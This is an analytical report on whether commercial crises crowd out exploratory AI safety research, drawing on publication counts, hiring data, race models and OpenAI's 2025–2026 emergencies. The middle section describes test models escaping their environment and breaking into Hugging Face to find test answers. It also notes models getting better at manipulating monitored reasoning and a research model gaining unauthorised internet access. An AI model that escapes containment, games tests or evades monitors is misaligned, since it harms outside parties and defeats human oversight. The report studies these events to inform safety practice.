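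They report that the yearly number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024. With Meta excluded, the fall was steepest at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the lab may have deliberately published less for competitive reasons, and that its move towards building Gemini probably contributed. However, papers also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no competing chatbot. Part of the fall may come from the database, perhaps because it was slow to add recent papers. Events at Google could explain only the extra decline at Google DeepMind compared with the universities.

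### More safety papers and a different mix

The most recent count covers the whole field instead of particular companies. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main programs of ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It mainly examines how rarely safety research considers racial harm, but it also tracks the subfields of safety research. The subfield counts below are approximate because they come from multiplying the published shares by the yearly totals.

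| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 (55.9% of safety papers) | 417 (32.5%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| Attacking, testing and constraining models | 6 (18%) | 770 (60%) |

The number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold, so their falling share doesn't show a retreat from exploratory research. The share fell because work on attacking, testing and constraining models grew even faster as chatbots came into wide use and gave researchers new systems to attack.

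Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an agent reasons and pursues goals, is a more plausible example of research being crowded out. Silva and Oduro found only 37 such papers in six years, with the count staying at about six a year while the conferences nearly tripled in size. But their 2020 figures rest on so few papers that one more or fewer would have changed a subfield's share by about three percentage points, and Silva and Oduro mark such years as unstable. Competition between companies is also not the obvious cause, since anyone can submit to these conferences, and a student choosing a topic in 2024 could get results much sooner by studying a language model than by proving a theorem about agents.

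These figures don't measure all the research companies produce. The count leaves out workshops, preprints and industry reports. It includes just 11 papers on evaluations for dangerous capabilities, although companies run such tests before releases. If conference papers leave out that much of the companies' applied work, they probably leave out much of their exploratory research too.

### Papers that come out late or never

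In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the lab had made publishing harder (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and the lab held some papers back for six months (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The delay applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

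The lab defended the changes, according to the blog post *Shifting Tides*. It said that researchers now learned early what they could publish, so they wasted less effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts could be true, because a lab can publish that many papers and still withhold the ones its competitors would most like to read.

Even a temporary delay in publication distorts paper counts. Suppose a team finishes four papers a month, two of which its managers consider strategic. In January the managers impose a six-month delay on strategic papers. The team then publishes two papers a month through June and four a month from July, although it finishes four every month. An outsider counting papers would conclude that the team had lost half its capacity for six months and then recovered. If the managers never released the strategic papers, the count would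 stay at two.

Safety papers may be especially likely to be withheld, because much safety research consists of finding weaknesses in models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. But the effect will differ by topic. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability is fairly unproblematic to publish, while some work on attacks could teach adversaries how to defeat a company's safeguards. A company that tightened its publication rules might therefore appear to have moved from robustness to interpretability even if its researchers had not changed what they studied.

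Competition also made companies other than Google DeepMind more secretive. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that, after ChatGPT set off a commercial race, leading AI firms asked employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. This secrecy does some of the same harm as cutting back safety research, because safety researchers elsewhere can't build on results they never see.

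Companies share some findings in blog posts and other forms instead of papers, and Delaney and colleagues left these out. Strauss and colleagues counted research posts from Anthropic and OpenAI but found Google's work through a database of publications. If a safety team stopped writing formal papers and posted shorter updates instead, its output would appear to fall in the first study and might appear to fall in the second, depending on the team's employer.

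AI writing tools, by contrast, raise the counts. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) linked the use of language models to 36% more papers per researcher on the preprint archive where many AI papers first appear. A team that kept publishing ten papers a quarter after all its members adopted these tools might have produced only about seven without them. The extra papers may still have substance, since the same tools help with coding and analysis. But a steady count of papers after 2023 is poor evidence that a company kept the same number of people on the work.

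### What the companies advertise

Hiring records reflect changes at a company sooner than papers do, and companies have to make most of these records public to attract applicants. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Using data from early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026) that sales and related work, including helping customers adopt AI, had become the largest category of postings at both companies.

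| Share of open jobs | Sales and related, a year earlier | Sales and related, March 2026 | Research, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17% | 31% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 28% | 7% |

The sales share rose by 14 percentage points at Anthropic and by 10 at OpenAI, which declared its code red that year. Since the increase was larger at the company that had not declared an emergency, the code red does not seem to be the main cause. The simplest explanation is rapid growth in business customers.

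Denain and Hutcheson give no earlier figure for research and no separate figure for safety. They report that 21 openings for chip development made up 3% of OpenAI's listings, which implies about 700 openings in all, so even a 7% share for research means about 50 openings. They warn that a single posting may lead to ten hires or none.

The newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* gives quite different counts for the same companies. It used an AI tool to sort openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found only seven research postings at OpenAI and none for its alignment team. Anthropic had the most safety jobs. The post offers three explanations for OpenAI's low number: its research teams were full, it was recruiting privately, or it had decided to turn existing research into products. The gap between seven research openings and about 50 probably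 reflects differences in timing, coverage and sorting as well as real changes in hiring, so the two counts can't be used to show a trend.

Jobs with "safety" in the title can involve different kinds of work. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety* advertises for several teams, whose concerns range from misaligned models to fraud and product policy. A count by title would include this job in the safety total, though much of the work sounds applied. Classifying jobs by their duties would be better. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from a research center at Georgetown University, did something similar for AI jobs in general. Its researchers defined the jobs by the skills they require and their contribution to building AI systems, then trained a program to find them among American postings from 2010 to February 2026.

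The most relevant hiring trend predates the code red. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists jobs that it thinks can help reduce the largest risks. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, published before December 2025, reported fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. The organization chooses which jobs to list, so a change in its standards could look like a change in hiring. If the decline was real, a low number of safety postings at OpenAI in early 2026 may be a continuation of it rather than an effect of the code red.

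Headcounts would be better evidence than job postings, but the available ones are rough. Epoch AI's database of AI companies takes its staff counts from company disclosures and the press. Market-research firms often report higher numbers for the same companies, according to *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, and nobody seems to know why. Switching from Epoch's counts to theirs partway through a time series would show growth that never happened. The counts also cover a company's whole staff, so calculating the share who work on safety would require a separate count of safety staff.

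### Designing a test around December 2025

Nobody appears to have published an event study of the code red's effect on safety research, even though Epoch AI's archive would supply much of the data. Such a study would compare OpenAI before and after December 1, 2025, with a group that the emergency did not affect.

The best starting measure is the number of new job postings each month for exploratory safety research. New postings are better than open ones because an old advertisement can stay up for months after a manager has lost interest in filling the job. Two people should sort the postings by job duties without seeing the dates, using the same rules for both companies. They should also sort postings for other long-term research, since the claim is that safety research loses more than other long-term research does.

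Each measure would respond after a different delay. The delays below are rough guesses.

| Measure | When an effect might appear | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New job postings | 1–3 months | Few postings, and no record of temporary transfers |
| Research staff | 3–12 months | No regular public count by type of work |
| Papers and research posts | 6–18 months | Publication rules and AI writing tools |

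The delay between doing research and publishing it helps to distinguish withheld papers from cuts to research. Researchers had mostly finished the work behind papers that appeared in January 2026 before the code red began. A sudden drop in papers that month would therefore suggest that managers were holding them back, while a drop that began in the autumn would fit a loss of research better. But by the autumn OpenAI had also cut its "side quests" and merged safety with research, so it would be hard to tell whether the code red or one of these changes caused the later drop.

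The "before" period should end in September because OpenAI was already at "code orange" in October. Hiring also varies with the season, so the study should compare the winter of 2025–26 with the previous winter if the archive goes back far enough.

No comparison group is ideal. Anthropic is in the same archive and competes for the same researchers, so it is similar to OpenAI but not independent of it. If a safety researcher left OpenAI for Anthropic because of the code red, the move would change both companies' records, and the gap between them would overstate OpenAI's loss. Google DeepMind is outside the archive, and its rise prompted the code red. It also had its own upheaval in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Google's chief executive, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff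 burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Safety jobs elsewhere could provide a third comparison. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyzes listings from the 80,000 Hours board, 43% of them for research. The listed jobs at universities and nonprofits would be less exposed to rivalry between companies.

An invented example shows why the comparison matters. Suppose the two companies advertised these numbers of exploratory safety jobs.

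| | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | 12 | −40% |
| Anthropic | 30 | 18 | −40% |

Job postings fell by 40% at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but only OpenAI had a code red, so a cause common to both companies is more likely than the code red. Perhaps both had filled their teams, or AI agents had taken over some junior work.

Researchers would usually estimate the effect with a model such as

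expected postings = exp(*company* + *month* + *βD*)

The *company* term accounts for the usual difference in size between the two companies, and the *month* term accounts for anything that affects both at once. *D* is 1 for OpenAI after the code red and 0 otherwise. The code red's effect, as a ratio, is exp(*β*). In the example it is (12 ÷ 20) ÷ (18 ÷ 30) = 1, which means no effect. Comparing the drops directly, 8 postings at OpenAI and 12 at Anthropic, would make it look as if the code red had helped safety hiring at OpenAI. This kind of model can also handle months with no postings, which avoids the adding-one problem that Campbell and Mau found in the European patent study.

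The numbers are so small that even a clean comparison would leave a lot of doubt. If postings vary as random counts usually do, the 95% range for the ratio in the example runs from about 0.4 to 2.5, which is consistent with anything from a 60% cut in safety hiring to a rise to two and a half times the expected level. Paper counts are also small. The three companies in Delaney and colleagues' study together published about eight safety papers a quarter, so a fall to five in one quarter could easily be chance.

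If the ratio turned out well below 1, OpenAI's postings for other long-term research would help show whether safety had lost more than comparable work.

Finding no change in job advertisements would also not show that the code red left exploratory safety research unaffected, because a manager who lends researchers to another team for eight weeks has no reason to stop advertising jobs.

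## What happens when the crisis is a safety failure?

In July 2026, less than eight months after its code red, OpenAI faced an emergency of its own making when some of its models left a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Altman was in charge during both emergencies and OpenAI had much the same rivals, so the main difference was the kind of threat. If leaders attend to whatever alarms them most, the safety failure should have shifted their attention to safety work, as Gemini 3 had shifted it to ChatGPT.

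### The break-in at Hugging Face

Booth reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models attacked Hugging Face instead, looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The breach did limited damage, but Booth points out that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

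OpenAI had warnings before the incident. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that a model had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not realize how significant the models' behavior was. NASA's managers had similarly treated loose foam as a maintenance problem.

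OpenAI also had monitors that might have prevented the breach. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but OpenAI had not switched them on for these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because staff had since improved the monitors with the incident in mind. Still, the immediate failure was in applied safety work. More exploratory research would probably not have stopped the break-in, although earlier research had produced the monitors.

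### What OpenAI gave up

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, so this was a separate safety alarm, OpenAI's second within three weeks.

The response delayed OpenAI's work on new models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable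 models again from September 20 to October 1, after its monitors caught a research model gaining limited internet access. At about the same time, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety tests. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Greg Brockman wrote on his blog that the incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a later post in which Brockman and Altman described the pauses as a competitive disadvantage. They were arguing for rules that would also bind their rivals, so they had a reason to emphasize the disadvantage, and they are not reported to have quantified it.

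It is plausible that pausing hurt OpenAI, because Anthropic, its closest rival in the business market, was not pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic had said its safeguards made one unnecessary. OpenAI's decision to pause anyway is good evidence that competition doesn't always come first, even at a company preparing to sell shares.

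OpenAI probably had motives besides fear of another incident. Its existing safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Staff were also pressing for caution. Three former employees said that 394 people at OpenAI signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, a number equal to about 12% of the company's staff in February. Helen Toner, a former board member, explained "pacing" as companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

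In August, OpenAI staff also told Wired that competitive pressure made safety hard to prioritize. They may have been describing how the company worked before the pause, or a pressure that continued through it. Either way, they complained while OpenAI was delaying its most important models for safety reasons, so the pause had evidently not resolved their concern.

### Where did the effort go?

OpenAI said it had "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment". It didn't say how many people moved, what they did before, or how long they would stay. It did publish a long list of work, which the table sorts using this report's definitions.

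| Work OpenAI announced, August–November 2026 | Type |
|---|---|
| Stronger barriers around models in training and testing | Applied |
| Wider monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Applied |
| Control Room, a system for stopping a model's work quickly | Applied |
| Safety documentation before a training run continues | Applied |
| Training against the behaviors behind the incident | Mostly applied |
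| Keeping models' reasoning readable as they improve | Mixed |
| General methods against unforeseen misalignment | Exploratory |
| Automating alignment research | Exploratory, and hard to separate from capability research |

Most of the specific commitments are to applied work. Even the new alignment training stays close to what went wrong. OpenAI is teaching models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents, and to keep within their permissions during long tasks. This fits Cyert and March's account of problemistic search, in which a missed target, here safety, prompts a search that begins near the symptom. OpenAI acknowledged that future incidents might not resemble this one and said that general techniques remained its priority, but it committed no staff or compute to that priority.

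The best evidence of interest in exploratory work is *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wrote that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. He also warned that monitoring a model's reasoning is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing it down. OpenAI is looking for ways to keep the reasoning readable and to combine it with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity.

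Pachocki's first priority is to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment, which is close to the plan OpenAI gave Superalignment in 2023. He doubts that anyone will produce a theory of generalization soon without help from more powerful AI. He says that, for now, checking whether alignment methods work is arguably more important than the methods themselves. So OpenAI had a scientific reason to favor monitoring, apart from any wish to prevent a second embarrassment.

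His essay also gives a little evidence against the squeeze claim. He wrote that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to benefit from important alignment advances that OpenAI had been working on "for a long time". If that work was under way by December 2025, at least some long-term safety research continued through the code red. He didn't say when the work began or whether it had slowed.

Other documents from the autumn are less informative about research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, focuses on containment, testing, monitoring and incident response. Exploratory research would be out of place in such a document, so its omission is only weak evidence about OpenAI's research.

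Total spending on safety would be a misleading measure of exploratory research here, because it can rise while exploratory research gets nothing more. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the model activity it covers. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and uses 6 for safety, the share Anthropic reported, with 3 of the 6 going to exploratory projects. If it now has to monitor activity that uses 50 units, monitoring will take another 10. Its safety compute rises from 6 units to 16, but exploratory research still has only 3, or less if some of the 10 came from the exploratory budget.

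Exploratory researchers may also have lost time to the emergency. Tomek Korbak joined OpenAI to study whether people can monitor models' reasoning, and then became the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident. Mikita Balesni, who studied the science of misalignment, also joined the investigation. The work was partly an opportunity, since researchers investigating models that break their rules can find questions that no planned experiment would have led them to. Neither has said how much other work he put aside.

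In August, OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment experiments, which is a better sign. During those weeks, safety work came ahead of capability research for resources. This is roughly the reverse of how competitive crises squeeze safety research, though perhaps only for applied work.

### Tighter control, but over what?

Threat rigidity also predicts tighter control and less use of information. OpenAI did add controls. Models and their safeguards must pass a review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A researcher who wants to experiment on the strongest models therefore has more requirements to meet than in June.

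Most of these rules address the failure directly. The models had got out partly because warnings didn't reach the people who could act on them, so it made sense to settle who must respond and who can stop a run. Some of the changes also gave more authority to people lower in the company. When a monitor raises its most serious alert, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research staff on call to pause the activity themselves unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

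OpenAI began collecting far more data on its models, published a long account of its own failure, and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate independently. This seems to contradict the theory's claim about information, but leaders can know much more about their models and still hear fewer opinions about what to research next. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether junior researchers found it harder to start an unusual safety project after July.

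The theory fits staff behavior better, because it predicts more open dissent when people blame their own group for the threat. The threat in December was Google, while the one in July came from OpenAI's own models and safeguards, and public dissent followed in the autumn.

### Three dismissals and a resignation

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who helped lead its work on safety cases. The three then published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied that a "thorough investigation" had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute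 over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI gave no details of what each person had done.

The researchers gave a detailed account in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, he tried to follow the company's policies, which OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He said that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and that senior leaders supported the work. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. By her account, she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

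All three denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Both sides describe a dispute about sensitive information, but they disagree over whether the rules were clear. On OpenAI's account, this was ordinary discipline at a company with valuable secrets. Another possible explanation is threat rigidity, meaning that leaders under strain withdrew freedom that researchers were used to. A third is competition, because Balesni's project required him to discuss monitoring with OpenAI's rivals. All three can be true, since a company might enforce a real rule more strictly when it is under pressure, and some of that pressure might come from competitors.

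We don't know when OpenAI wrote the policies, whether it had tolerated similar conduct before July, or how it treats capability researchers who share comparable details, so the dismissals are weak evidence for the squeeze claim. OpenAI also fired the three at about the time it ended its second pause and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which doesn't fit a simple story in which it had stopped caring about safety.

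The dismissals could affect exploratory research, whatever the reason for them. Korbak and two colleagues warned that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak and no longer knew where the limits were. A researcher in that position might choose a project that needs no outside collaborators, even if a project that needs them would be better. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to limit outside evaluators. In November, the company still said that outside parties tested its most capable models.

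David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at about the same time and explained why in The Atlantic. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026), he called his former colleagues smart and hardworking but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's layers of backup and slow planning. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

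Robinson described steady pressure to launch that persisted through two pauses. He mainly proposes improving applied safety work, so we can learn little about exploratory research from his resignation. The nuclear comparison also leaves out that Hausman's reactors had a federal inspector at every plant, regardless of the owner's views on the schedule.

### Problems that have not caused an incident

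In each crisis, OpenAI's leaders focused on the threat they faced. In December 2025 the company postponed products to improve ChatGPT, and in August 2026 it postponed models to improve its safeguards. Two emergencies at one company can't establish a rule, and the second response was also partly due to an existing policy and pressure from staff. But the two cases suggest that OpenAI's leaders don't automatically put products ahead of safety in a crisis.

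Exploratory research could still lose out, because in both emergencies the firmest commitments went to work near the symptom, and some problems have produced no symptom yet. Pachocki, for example, thinks it crucial that future AI systems keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them. A rival's launch makes that problem look remote, and while a break-in makes it look more important, it also gives the same researchers months of urgent work on barriers and monitors.

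The Astra case shows that a company can act on a problem before it causes harm. OpenAI slowed the model because of a test result, and its rules already set a threshold that determined how leaders had to respond, although the recent break-in must have made them more willing to act. Many exploratory problems have no such test. For example, nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model's values will hold when it thinks it is alone, and developing a way to measure this is exploratory research.

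## Can companies keep exploratory safety research going while they compete?

A company that funds exploratory safety research may fall behind rivals that spend their money on better products instead, and so face its next crisis sooner. Researchers have modeled this problem in several ways, and they disagree about whether competition reduces safety work.

### A race in which both companies cut too much

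*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

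A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies have *e* = 1. Chance sets each one's capability between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own or the other's.

| Company A's safety | Company B's safety | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
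|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With full precautions, each company has an even chance of winning. If A cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60%, which outweighs the added risk of disaster. B then has a reason to cut too. They stop at 0.5, where the added risk from a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. Each company still wins half the time, but half of all races now end in disaster. Both would prefer the first row, but neither can keep that outcome unless the other also keeps full precautions.

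The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With five companies, safety falls to 0.2, but with two companies and *e* = 0.5, neither cuts safety at all. In the real AI market, a company in second place can still earn billions, which suggests that *e* is below 1. But there are more than two companies. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more companies also shifts resources towards speed.

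The version closest to a competitive crisis is the one in which the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. The leader therefore becomes less careful when it sees a rival catching up. In the two-company example, knowing each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

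The precautions Armstrong and colleagues describe apply to a single system in a single race, so they resemble applied safety work more than research that could improve many later systems.

### When customers reward safety

Competition can also push safety spending up. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot saves each firm money but sometimes makes costly mistakes, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancellation. The provider and the firms can both pay for extra safety training. Each unit a firm sells then costs it

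cost = *a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *k* is the amount of safety training the firm does itself, and *n* is the amount the provider does. The provider's training is less specific to the firm's business, so *ρ* is less than 1. With a higher *β*, extra training reduces accidents faster. The penalty for too little training is *b*, and *a* is the cost that would remain if training were perfect. The similarity of the firms' products is *γ*, which ranges from near 0 (unrelated) to near 1 (almost identical).

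A firm whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Firms that maximized their joint profit wouldn't count customers taken from each other as a gain, so they would invest less in safety than competing firms do. But competition also lowers each firm's sales and profits, leaving it less money to invest and fewer sales on which to recover the investment.

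The table applies Tsoy's formulas to two firms, with *β* = 1. It sets safety investment at 100 for firms with unrelated products.

| Similarity of products (*γ*) | Investment that maximizes joint profit | Investment by competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 92 |
| 0.9 | 69 | 93 |

Close rivals invest much more in safety than would maximize their joint profit, but still less than firms with no real competition. Whether competition helps safety therefore depends on which of these two levels of investment it is compared with.

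The result is less encouraging for the provider, which corresponds to a frontier AI company in this model. Its safety training benefits every firm that uses the chatbot, but it receives only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. The main model also has only one provider, so it doesn't describe competition between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which much exploratory research studies.

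### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff.

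The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize, but a setback could wipe out everything that player had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The data did not support the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

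The paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The evidence on falling behind was weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of a lead was slightly in the opposite direction.

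Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show what people would do without competition. It suggests that carelessness can spread from one company to another, and perhaps that restraint can too. It is less relevant to exploratory research, because nothing in the game resembled a project that might take several years to produce useful results or might never produce any.

### What customers can't see

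Customers notice when a chatbot gives bad advice or an AI agent deletes their files, and they can switch to a competitor. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to pay for applied safety work, at least on failures that customers can see.

Customers have little basis for comparing companies on exploratory safety research. They could hardly tell, for example, which of two companies had funded a study of how models' values carry over to new situations. Nobody knows beforehand whether such a study will succeed, and if it succeeds and the company publishes it, rivals can use the result for free.

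A company could keep a safety result secret, but then the result would protect only its own models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a disaster at any company leaves every company with nothing. To the extent that this is realistic, a company has a selfish reason to give its safety results away, though not necessarily to fund the research. Competition could therefore make a company's products more reliable while its exploratory research shrinks.

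### Setting resources aside

The most direct protection is to reserve compute that executives can't reassign in an emergency. The main evidence is discouraging, because OpenAI never delivered the 20% of compute it pledged to its Superalignment team. But that pledge had no schedule and left executives free to refuse requests. A stronger rule would give researchers a set amount of compute every quarter, increase it as the company's total grew, and let them use it without approval.

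The rule could also allow borrowing. Suppose a company reserves 3 units of compute a week for exploratory safety research and borrows 2 of them each week during an eight-week code red. It could return the compute by giving the researchers 5 units a week for the next eight weeks. The research would still be delayed, but a temporary cut would be less likely to become permanent.

The main weakness of a rule reserving compute is that whoever makes it can usually repeal it, unless the board or an outside body has to agree. Reserved compute also helps only researchers who are short of compute. Google DeepMind's safety team said in early 2025 that it was short of people rather than compute.

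A separate unit with its own budget would protect staff as well as chips. Its head could approve unusual projects, and managers elsewhere couldn't borrow its researchers for a launch, so the unit would in effect have its own slack. The newspapers Gilbert studied responded more flexibly when their online venture had its own organization, which gives some support for this approach.

However, a separate lab can still be vulnerable if it depends on the rest of the company for resources, as Meta's FAIR did for compute. A separate unit is also easy to cut, because executives can close it with one decision and see exactly how much they would save.

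### Would protected researchers lose touch?

A serious objection to protecting researchers from product work is that they may lose touch with the models their company is building. They could spend years on a method that works only on small or outdated systems because no product launch would expose the problem. DeepMind's researchers moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders after trying them on practical tasks. A more isolated team might have kept working on them for much longer.

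Researchers can keep up with current models without meeting product deadlines. They need access to the newest models, including unreleased ones, and regular conversations with the people who train them. A protected unit could test its methods on the latest model once a year and have researchers from outside the unit help judge the results. Its total budget would not depend on those results, although its head might move money from a failed method to a better one.

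It also helps if some safety researchers work on questions that aren't tied to current models. Researchers who study only today's products will be late to find dangers that appear only in more capable systems.

Annual tests would not remove the risk entirely. Judges may prefer projects with clear results, and researchers will learn to propose them. The unit would then shift towards predictable, short-term work, as March predicted, even with a secure budget.

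### Money and scrutiny from outside

A company in crisis can't take back a grant it has already paid. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It supports independent research through its AI Safety Fund, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. A fellowship can also protect an individual researcher. If an outside funder pays their salary for two years, they can finish a project after the host company has lost interest in it.

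Tsoy's model also gives a reason to use public money, because a subsidy could compensate a company for benefits it can't charge for. But the subsidy would have to be restricted to exploratory research, or the company might spend it on applied work it would have done anyway.

The main weakness of outside funding is that it doesn't provide access to unreleased models, and a fellow it pays for inside a company still needs the company's chips. A fund that depends on AI companies for money may also receive less in the years when those companies are under the most pressure.

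Companies could also publish how many people and how much compute they devote to exploratory safety research. Leaders could still cut those resources, but staff, investors and regulators would see the cut and could ask why. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, although most of the industry's risk management remained voluntary. These frameworks are plans for managing risk and don't show how many people work on open questions.

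An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that companies will sometimes publish sensitive numbers. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures on how its models had improved during pre-training. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic published its own figures within two weeks. These figures concern capabilities rather than safety staff, but the exchange shows that a company may respond to a rival's disclosure with its own.

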